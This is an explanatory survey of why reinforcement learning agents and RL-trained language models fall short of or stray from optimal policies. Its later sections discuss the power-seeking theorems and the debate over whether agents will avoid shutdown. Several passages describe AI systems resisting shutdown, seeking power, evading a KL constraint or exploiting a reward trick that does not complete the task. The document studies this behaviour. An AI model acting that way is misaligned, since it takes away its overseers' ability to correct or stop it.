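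The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The free energy formula suggests how inductive bias could make training likely to find it. Suppose the λ of seeking the cheese is 10 larger than that of going to the corner, and going to the corner loses 0.8 in every distinguishing level. If 10% of training levels are distinguishing, the difference in gaps is 0.08 and the switch to seeking the cheese comes after about 840 episodes. If 1% are, it comes after about 11,700. If none are, the switch never comes, because the gaps are equal and the simpler policy's advantage only grows. This calculation applies to gradient descent only if the conjecture about the posterior is right, but it shows why preferring a simpler policy to a better one and choosing between tied policies may be the same process with different amounts of evidence.

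### How many revealing levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this by training agents with PPO on randomly drawn levels of three grid tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and the agent reliably went to the cheese once distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. Their version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. In the third task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough. Training for much longer made the agent slightly more robust in the dish task, which is consistent with the idea that more evidence favours the more complex policy.

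In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. Small variations in every level can also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. Variation was less effective in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Nobody has a formula that predicts what share of training levels must be varied for a new task.

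If the levels that distinguish between policies are rare, a training method can search for them. An agent that goes to the corner has a large gap from optimal in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so choosing the levels with the largest gaps tends to find them. The ideal version of this method is minimax regret, in which the learner minimises its gap on the worst possible selection of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy whose worst-case gap is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of optimal under every mixture of the available levels, including the one it meets after training. When the agent can observe which level it is in, this follows because a single policy can be optimal on every level. The smallest possible worst-case gap is then zero, so a policy within ε of it has a gap of at most ε on every level.

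Practical methods only approximate this ideal. One method keeps a store of the levels with the largest estimated gaps, trains on those, and regularly samples new levels to check whether any belong in the store. Another method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Estimating a gap requires the highest possible return in the level, which these methods usually approximate with the highest return observed there so far. The researchers also tried using the exact value, computed by a program that solves each level.

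When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of the share random sampling needed. ACCEL with exact gaps was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, the smallest positive share tested. But with estimated gaps, it did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. Levels with many keys and few chests rarely produce a high return by luck, so the method underestimated their highest possible return. It therefore underestimated the gap too, and passed over the levels it needed.

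Searching for levels that distinguish between the policies also requires that such levels exist and that the reward is correct in them. If no training level distinguishes between the policies, a method that only reselects levels cannot help, though ACCEL could prevent the failure when its edits were able to move the cheese away from the corner. A correct reward is harder to ensure in practice, since designers are most likely to make mistakes about situations they rarely think of.

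### Which starting states did training explore?

In the cheese and coin tasks, it is hard to say why training chose one tied policy over another. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a much simpler problem in which they could derive the answer. The state is a vector x, and a controller has to bring it to zero. At each step the controller applies a control Kx, where K is a matrix that training adjusts, and the next state is

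Ax + BKx

where the matrices A and B describe the system. The cost is the squared length of the state, added up over H steps. In their version, controls are free and strong enough to cancel any movement, so a controller is optimal from a given starting state if it sends that state to zero in one step.

If the training episodes start from too few states to cover every direction, infinitely many controllers are optimal in training. They all send the training states to zero, but they can do anything in directions perpendicular to those states. The researchers ask which of these controllers policy gradient finds when it uses exact gradients and starts from K = 0.

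They proved that the updates change the controller only in directions that the system visits during training. Suppose the state has two coordinates, every training episode starts at (1, 0), and B leaves the controls unchanged. If A also leaves the state unchanged, the state never moves off the first axis, so training doesn't change how the controller responds to the second coordinate. After training, the controller sends (1, 0) to zero immediately but leaves (0, 1) where it is for the whole episode, at an extra cost of H.

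Now suppose A swaps the two coordinates. The untrained system then moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back, so training covers both directions even though every episode starts in the same place. With a suitable learning rate, policy gradient reaches an optimal controller for the training state in one update. This controller also cancels 5/6 of the movement from (0, 1) if episodes last 10 steps, and 50/51 if they last 100.

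The controller learns about (0, 1) only while it is still bad at its task, because it never visits (0, 1) again once it sends (1, 0) straight to zero. Two agents with the same perfect score can therefore behave differently in unfamiliar situations if they happened to explore different states early in training. The starting parameters also matter, because the updates don't change a controller's initial behaviour in directions it never visits. A language model likewise brings biases from pretraining into reinforcement learning.

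The result also shows that not every measure of simplicity predicts which policy training selects, so the claim that training selects simple policies predicts little unless it specifies the measure. In linear regression with many perfect solutions, gradient descent from zero finds the one whose parameters have the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). In the control problem, the optimal controller with the smallest norm does nothing in the untrained directions, but policy gradient does not select it in the swapping system. This does not contradict the work on the local learning coefficient, which measures volume rather than the size of the parameters.

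For randomly generated systems, Razin and colleagues proved that the first update improves the controller's average performance in the untrained directions. With ten coordinates and two-step episodes, the guaranteed improvement is at most about 0.002% of the error of a controller that does nothing in those directions, and it shrinks rapidly as episodes get longer. In experiments, they found that the dependence on exploration extends to non-linear systems and neural network controllers. They suggest that engineers could improve performance in new situations by choosing the training start states more deliberately.

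## Does reinforcement learning on language models come close to the optimum?

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from the base model, a policy that learned to predict text during pretraining and so already makes some answers much more likely than others. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a verifier, a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For tasks such as summarising, which no program can check, it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

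*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the de facto standard algorithm for training with a verifier. GRPO is a variant of PPO without a value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often about 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

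### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives an answer y the probability a(y) and the new policy gives it q(y), then KL(q, a) is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over answers that the new policy writes. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(q, a)

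where β is the weight of the penalty. To find the optimum, define a new distribution

p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β × log Z − β × KL(q, p)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore recommends thinking of this kind of training as matching a target distribution rather than maximising reward.

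With a verifier, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). The table shows how often the optimal policy succeeds.

| Base model's success rate | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a thousand | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| One in ten | 94% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

In the first row, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the optimal policy from one that almost always fails to one that almost always succeeds. A policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence from the base model of at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8. At a β of 0.1, the KL penalty is therefore at least 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1, so a perfect policy would score worse than the untrained base model. At 0.05, the minimum penalty is 0.69, so a perfect policy can score better than the base model.

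A model that succeeds 2.2% of the time could therefore be exactly optimal for its training objective. Someone who looked only at the reward would see a gap of 0.98 and conclude that optimisation had failed, as with the agent trained at one discount factor and judged at another. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Some researchers have recently dropped the penalty altogether because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

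The penalty can also be too weak to prevent unwanted behaviour. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something its designers would never accept. A policy that always did it would incur a penalty of β × log(1,000), which is only about 0.35 at a β of 0.05. If the behaviour raised the reward by more than that, the policy would score higher overall despite the penalty.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, studied this problem for a base model that uses Bayesian inference to predict what a trusted policy would do. They showed theoretically that a KL constraint to such a model does not reliably control an advanced agent. Roughly, a predictor that is still uncertain about the trusted policy has to give some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, so the agent can take those actions with only a small KL penalty.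 They write that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but their experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice. They propose a different principle for constraining the agent, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Pretraining as exploration

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. An agent that chose tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof. If the base model writes one in a thousand attempts, pretraining has already done nearly all the exploration.

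A success rate of one in a thousand is still low for GRPO. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of groups, every reward is 0, so no answer is better than average and the reward has no effect on the update. The learner has to sample about 63 groups on average to see one success, or about 62,500 if the base model succeeds once in a million attempts. The reward also has no effect when every answer in a group is correct, so the model learns most from problems of medium difficulty. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially scarce when the domain or style of reasoning is new to the model.

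Unlimited sampling would not fully solve the problem, because the exact gradient is small too. For any one prompt, the gradient of expected reward is the covariance between an answer's reward and the change in parameters that makes that answer more likely, so it cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward times the typical size of that change. With a verifier, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.03 when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts and 0.001 when it succeeds once in a million. The gradient is also small when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if a much better answer exists. A prompt can thus have a large optimality gap and almost no gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which strengthens the signal from groups with mixed results, but groups whose rewards are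 all equal still provide no signal.

### What must the base model cover?

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the dependence on the base model. They define the coverage coefficient as

C = max over prompts and answers of p(y)/a(y)

where p is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Informally, C is the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before seeing a high reward by chance. For a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, C is about a million at a β of 0.05. At a β of 0.1 it is only about 22,000, because the target policy itself rarely succeeds.

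Their results distinguish between the number of answers the learner generates and the number it has to check. Checking can take more time or money than generating if it requires a person or a slow program. Methods like PPO explore passively, by sampling from the current policy. Online DPO is one such method, and the number of checks it needs grows in proportion to C, up to a cap of about exp(maximum reward/β).

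Active exploration can greatly reduce the number of checks. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm generates many answers from the base model but, in its first phase, checks only those that differ enough from the ones already checked. The number of checks it needs depends on how many features describe an answer, and hardly at all on C.

However, no algorithm in their framework can avoid generating the answers. They proved that unless the learner checks a sizeable share of all possible answers, the number it must generate grows at least in proportion to C, again up to a cap that rises exponentially as β falls. In the proof, the base model rarely writes the single hidden answer that has a high reward. The learner can either keep sampling from the base model until that answer appears or search through exponentially many possible parameter settings.

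The bound applies to sampling whole answers. A solution with many steps is like the combination lock, which takes far fewer attempts if the learner can tell after each step whether it is right so far. Foster and colleagues proved that exploring step by step can replace C with a much smaller coefficient for single tokens, though this requires further assumptions about the optimal policy and its value function. The method depends on returning to a partial answer and continuing from there, much as Go-Explore returned to saved positions in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is easy with a language model, because the learner can give it the partial answer as a prompt.

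These results assume that training reweights the base model using a fixed set of features, roughly as if it changed only the network's last layer. Full training also changes the features, so success on easier problems may improve coverage of harder ones, an effect the theory doesn't capture.

### Adding abilities or sharpening existing ones?

Training depends so heavily on what the base model already does that some researchers doubt it teaches anything new. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

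Pass@k can rank two models differently than average success rate does. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. After training, the model solves the first problem in 40% of attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises to 20% but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with verifiers. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up when both had many. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training achieves. By contrast, distillation,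 which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new reasoning patterns. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

They also compared six popular algorithms, taking the base model's abilities as the upper limit. All six performed similarly and remained far from that limit. So even if training can only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent, these algorithms don't do so as fully as they could.

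Other researchers argue that these training runs were too short or used the wrong problems. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to do this, and attributes the failure to a missing signal, since every attempt fails on the problems that most require new reasoning. A curriculum, which orders the problems by difficulty, could help. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, groups of 16 attempts would contain a success about 1,000 times as often.

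Whether a solution is "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so its pass@k approaches 100% on any solvable problem as k grows. Pass@k at 256 or 1,024 attempts separates likely solutions from unlikely ones, but it cannot show that a solution was absent.

### A closer look at one trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what training with GRPO changed in Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on 120 others from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also built a hybrid that runs the base and trained models together. The hybrid takes the trained model's token where the two models' most likely next tokens differ, and samples from the base model everywhere else. It used the trained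 model's token about 4% of the time.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model was gone by 256 attempts, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found. The result was similar for an 8-billion-parameter version.

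These figures give a rough lower limit on the optimality gap. The base model found the right answer to 61.6% of the problems within 256 attempts, so a policy that always gave those answers would score 61.6% with one attempt. The trained model scored 19.8%, at least 41.8 percentage points below the optimum on this test. Part of the gap is a failure to generalise, because the test problems were not in the training set. Some of the base model's successes may also be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and training could hardly have taught the model to repeat lucky guesses on new problems.

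The hybrid's results suggest that the trained model had learned useful choices at a small number of points. In the main run, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. At 256 attempts, it beat the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar in size but less certain. The higher accuracy therefore did not require losing the ability to solve some problems, at least if one can run two models.

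Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of reproducing the improvement. The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but rules that inserted this word into the base model's answers lowered its success rate, in one case from 10% to 4.5%.

They also tested literal sharpening by sampling as if each answer's probability had been raised to the fourth power. This recovered 18% to 27% of the improvement on an easier set of problems, depending on the model, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Sharpening makes likely answers more likely whether or not they are right. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.2, the fourth power makes the wrong answer about five times as likely as the right one. Reinforcement learning can reverse their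 order because the verifier scores them differently. So "sharpening" is a misleading name for what training does, even if the base model could already produce every solution.

Another experiment, which used a reward model, shows that training can stop short of the optimum. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with methods that first train a reward model on the same pairs. The paper proves that the two approaches have the same optimum if the policy and the reward model are equally flexible and optimisation is perfect. In practice, a small model trained with DPO wrote summaries that an AI judge preferred to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. Training it further on its own new summaries, ranked by a reward model, raised this to 59.3% without additional human data. The paper's leading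 hypothesis is that judging summaries is easier than writing them, so learning a good reward model first narrows the search for a good policy.

### Entropy collapse

One reason training falls short of the optimum may be that the model stops exploring. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. A policy that picks between two tokens with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the first token 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056. In entropy collapse, this number falls very low during training.

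*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the collapse as a feedback loop, similar to the one that makes on-policy learners settle on a worse action once they stop trying the alternatives. Raising the probability of successful tokens lowers entropy only if those tokens are already likely, though the guide says it does so by definition. In the two-token example, raising a token's probability from 1% to 10% would increase the entropy from 0.056 to 0.33. Collapse happens because the policy mostly samples, and so mostly reinforces, tokens that are already likely.

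Research on the causes of entropy collapse supports this more careful version. According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues showed that updates to tokens with high probability and high advantage systematically reduce entropy. *R^3* (2026) credits the same researchers with observing that entropy collapses early in training, which limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. In its experiments, models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy.

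*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature during training, which makes the choice of tokens more random, postpones the collapse without preventing it. Other remedies include changing PPO's clipping rule, rebalancing successful and failed answers, and adding a KL penalty. Raising the temperature after training may not restore the lost range. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on their trained model, and none closed its gap to the hybrid at 256 attempts.

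A policy with low entropy can still be close to optimal. If a problem has one correct answer and the verifier accepts only one way of writing it, the optimal policy for that problem has zero entropy. Entropy collapse is harmful when it happens before the model has found good answers to other problems, or when the model later faces new problems that require different approaches.

### Many optimal policies, one survivor

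Problems usually have many correct answers, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1. A policy that always writes the same correct answer therefore scores as well as one that writes many different correct answers. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies are optimal, and that the reward alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

In theory, a small KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with all incorrect answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. If the base model writes one correct answer twice as often as another, so does the filtered model. It therefore keeps all the variety compatible with always being right.

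Real training can miss this target for two reasons. The network may be unable to represent the filtered model, which Dymetman calls the misspecification gap. Training may also fail to find the best policy the network can represent, which is the optimisation gap. These gaps correspond roughly to the representation and learning shortfalls, except that the target here includes closeness to the base model as well as reward.

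Dymetman illustrates the first problem with a language that has three tokens and sequences of length three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are the same, as they are in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The base model writes a valid sequence 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it picks the last token without access to the first. It therefore cannot represent the filtered model, but it can always write valid sequences by repeating one token, as in 000, 111 and 222.

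| β | What the trained policy writes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases; the rest spread over many sequences | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%) or 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 000 in 99.3% of cases | 0.06 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At the lowest penalties, the policy earns almost the highest possible reward but loses nearly all of its variety. This loss of variety is why a model can have a tiny optimality gap on a training problem and still do worse than the base model when given many attempts at a new one.

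Dymetman attributes the collapse to misspecification, but this can't explain the last step, from three sequences to one. That step is an optimisation gap. A policy that repeats whichever token it starts with would write 000, 111 and 222, all valid, and would stay closer to the base model than one that writes only 000. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective, and the network can represent it, but gradient ascent didn't find it. Dymetman does find an optimisation gap in a version where the policy conditions on both earlier tokens and so can represent the filtered model. There, the policy still collapsed when trained from the base model with a small β, but starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the problem.

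A toy model by the research group Geodesic shows why gradient ascent has this tendency. Suppose a softmax policy has three actions, two of which earn a reward of 1 while the third earns nothing. The two good actions have the same advantage, but the more likely one gains more from every update because the policy takes it more often. Geodesic proves that this action's lead keeps growing when the gradients are exact. If the two good actions start with probabilities of 6% and 3%, their probabilities are about 96% and 3% by the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time. The filtered model would keep the ratio at two to one.

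When updates are based on sampled actions, chance can determine which action the policy comes to favor. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with the two good actions equally likely ended with very different mixtures of them, depending on which action the policy sampled early on. The differences were smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Early luck and small initial preferences may therefore determine features of a trained model that do not affect the reward, such as the style of its reasoning.

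When the rewards are unequal, the starting point can delay learning the better approach. Geodesic also simulated one approach that earns 0.8 on average and another that always earns 1. If the first approach starts out likelier, the better one can take as long to recover as the rare actions in the convergence results, and a real training run may end before it does. In Geodesic's example, the approach that earns 1 is a trick that doesn't complete the task, so the designers would prefer the policy to fall short of the optimum. Geodesic stresses that these toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

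### Giving hard problems more weight

Some of the shortfall may come from how the standard objective, the average success rate, weights problems. Raising the success rate on one problem from 0.1% to 1.1% improves the average as much as raising it on another from 50% to 51%. But the gradient is much larger for the second problem, so training concentrates on problems the model already solves about half the time.

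Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising the average logarithm of the success rate instead, as ordinary supervised training does. Raising the first problem to 1.1% is then worth about 120 times as much as raising the second to 51%. The two objectives are related by

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

where p is the success rate on a problem. The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability of failing k times in a row, so maximising log p means improving pass@k for every k at once, with less weight on larger k. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

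Their method, MaxRL, makes a small change to the REINFORCE update. REINFORCE adds up the contributions of the successful answers and divides by the number of samples, N, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. Tajwar and colleagues proved that the average MaxRL update follows the gradient of the first N terms of the series. More samples therefore improve the objective by including more terms, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

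The extra weight is limited when N, the number of samples per problem, is small. MaxRL multiplies the standard objective's gradient for a problem with success rate p by (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. With 16 samples, this factor is about 2 for a success rate of 50% and about 16 for a success rate of 0.1%. The full logarithm would multiply the gradient by 1,000 for a success rate of 0.1%.

To test the method where the exact answer is available, the researchers trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs, giving it a reward of 1 for naming the right class out of 1,000. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with 1,024 samples per photograph. MaxRL improved with more samples, and with enough of them it closely followed ordinary supervised training. REINFORCE's failure was mostly a learning shortfall, because the network could represent a good classifier and even random guessing would name the right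 class at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

On mathematics problems, language models trained with MaxRL used repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as those trained with GRPO. If the model can learn to solve every problem, both objectives have the same optimum, and MaxRL only changes how training reaches it. If it can't, MaxRL may accept a lower average success rate so that the model solves more of the problems at least some of the time. MaxRL also makes no update when all N answers to a problem fail, so it still depends on the base model to produce the first success.

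## Is the optimal policy a good guide to what trained agents do?

A suboptimal trained agent can still behave like an optimal policy in some respects. For example, a chess program that makes occasional mistakes will still capture an undefended queen. Researchers disagree about how much optimal policies can tell us about trained agents. This matters because several well-known arguments that AI could become dangerous start from what an optimal agent would do.

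### The exchange between Turner and Ngo

Alexander Turner, who led the paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, debated the question online with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Turner argued that engineers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so researchers should know what the optimum looks like even if training never gets there. If a safety proposal would fail at the optimum, its supporters need a good explanation of why training will stop somewhere safer. Turner also wanted to start with optimal policies because it is easier to prove results about them than about policies with a gap of ε, and more realistic cases can be added later.

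Ngo replied that the convergence proofs don't extend to neural networks, so they cover almost none of the agents people care about. He also thought that an optimal policy was a different kind of thing from a skill, and compared an optimal tabular policy to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. In an environment like the real world, he said, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex, and finding it would take infinite computation. The optimal "policy" for humans would probably have us born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do. He knew almost nothing about the best way to play the video game *StarCraft*, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for it, would not take over the world.

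Turner accepted that optimal policies are sometimes a poor guide to what real agents do. If the laws of physics gave godlike powers to anyone who performed a certain convoluted series of actions, most optimal policies would perform it at once, but no real agent would know to. He thought avoiding shutdown was different. People can easily see that most goals are easier to achieve if you keep running, so a capable agent should see it too, whether or not its policy is optimal. Similarly, Turner couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let Turner checkmate him in two moves.

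This use of the optimum is more modest, since it only rules out bad choices that are easy to avoid. Ngo doubted even this, because what counts as a bad choice depends on the agent's goals, and the goals that networks learn may look nothing like reward functions. Training might be much better at producing agents that follow rules than agents that plan towards outcomes. Rule-following agents could do well on almost any reward function without ever trying to preserve themselves.

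The evidence on convergence mostly favours Ngo. Anyone who modelled KataGo as an optimal player would not have expected it to lose almost every game to an adversarial policy. But Turner's narrower point also has support. Leela Chess Zero almost never gave away a won four-piece endgame, so knowing the result of optimal play would have been enough to predict its actual results very well.

Turner later changed his mind. He wrote that Ngo had been "very right" to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still finds the power-seeking theorems interesting, but thinks they may instead describe the plans of a trained agent, if it has its own goals and plans towards them using its own picture of the world. On this reading, we can learn little from the theorems about the reward function that engineers used in training.

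### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward for the state it is already in, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

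Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and an agent at a junction must pick one state and stay there forever. If only one state is available, the junction's power is 1/2. With two, the better one has an average reward of 2/3, so the power is 2/3. With three, it is 3/4.

The theorems concern which actions are optimal when the same rewards are assigned to different states. Suppose going left shuts the agent down, while going right lets it choose between two other final states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three states. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. If there were 999 alternatives to shutdown and all the rewards differed, shutdown would be optimal in one of every 1,000 assignments.

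The general condition is that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, with different states in the same roles. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements then favour the action with more options as favour the other. One version of the result holds for every discount factor but requires symmetries that few environments have. Another covers more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It implies that such agents tend to avoid shutdown if they have other states to stay in. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an adjacent ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's real score.

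"Most" here means most rearrangements, with each counted equally. It is not the probability that a real agent will avoid shutdown, because designers do not assign rewards at random. If they give the highest reward to shutting down on request, the optimal policy shuts down on request. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems apply only to finite MDPs that the agent can fully observe. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

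### From optimality to retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument doesn't need optimality. A decision-making procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings, such as by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, reliably changes its choice from the first set to the second. Suppose every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. Then within each family of rearranged settings, at least n times as many lead to survival as to shutdown. In the example with three final states, n is 2.

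An agent can choose badly and still have the same tendency to survive as an optimal agent. One that always picked the outcome with the lowest reward would have the largest possible optimality gap, but it would choose shutdown in two of the six assignments, as an optimal agent would. By contrast, an agent that always chose shutdown, whatever the rewards, would not be retargetable, so the theorem would not apply to it.

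For trained agents, retargetability is a property of the training process, and it depends on exploration. Turner and Tadepalli discuss a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent earns a reward for each item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword is a few rooms away. An algorithm that can explore those rooms will train a policy that stays near the start if the key is worth more than the sword, and one that leaves if the engineers swap the two rewards. DQN can't get out of the first room, so no choice of item rewards will make it leave. Go-Explore can probably be retargeted because it reaches so much of the game.

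Turner and Tadepalli therefore suggest that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because a method that can train agents for many tasks is more useful. If they are right, the optimality gap matters less than how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward. A large gap caused by poor exploration would weaken the tendency, but an agent that pursued the right outcome clumsily could still show it.

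This version still counts reward functions, so it has the same problem when designers choose them carefully. To extend the argument to real-world agents, Turner and Tadepalli also have to assume that different rewards would train agents to have different internal goals, an assumption they label as speculation.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar apply the argument to an agent that has already been trained on a particular reward function and then faces a choice about shutdown that never came up in training. Many reward functions agree on everything that happened in training but disagree about new situations. If the agent's goal could be any of these, the rewards for new states can be swapped without changing anything the agent experienced in training.

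Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent can either shut down and collect a reward once, or move to a state where it can stay and collect a reward at every step. If the rewards are 5 for shutting down and 0.2 per step for staying, staying is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so shutting down is optimal. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 50 and shutting down worth 0.2, so avoiding shutdown is optimal. If the rewards are instead 2 for shutting down and 1 per step for staying, avoiding shutdown is optimal both before and after the swap. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal at least as often as shutting down.

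The argument is closer to real training than the original theorem because it takes the reward function as given. But it assumes that the agent has learned a goal, and it counts goals without accounting for which ones networks tend to learn. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fitted the training data, and inductive bias strongly favoured the second. Counting the goals that fit would not have predicted this. If training similarly favoured goals that make an agent indifferent to shutdown, the count would give the wrong answer.

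### How strong a conclusion do the theorems support?

Philosophers call the wider idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things, such as power, are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to using the leading theorems, including the three discussed here, as evidence that AI threatens human existence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also examines other defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking agents will disempower humanity.

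In the *Pac-Man* result, an agent that dodges a ghost seeks power in the formal sense because it has more options alive than dead. This is far from showing that an advanced agent would disempower people. That conclusion also requires showing that the agent could do so, that its goals would make this worthwhile, and that easier ways of keeping its options open would not be enough.

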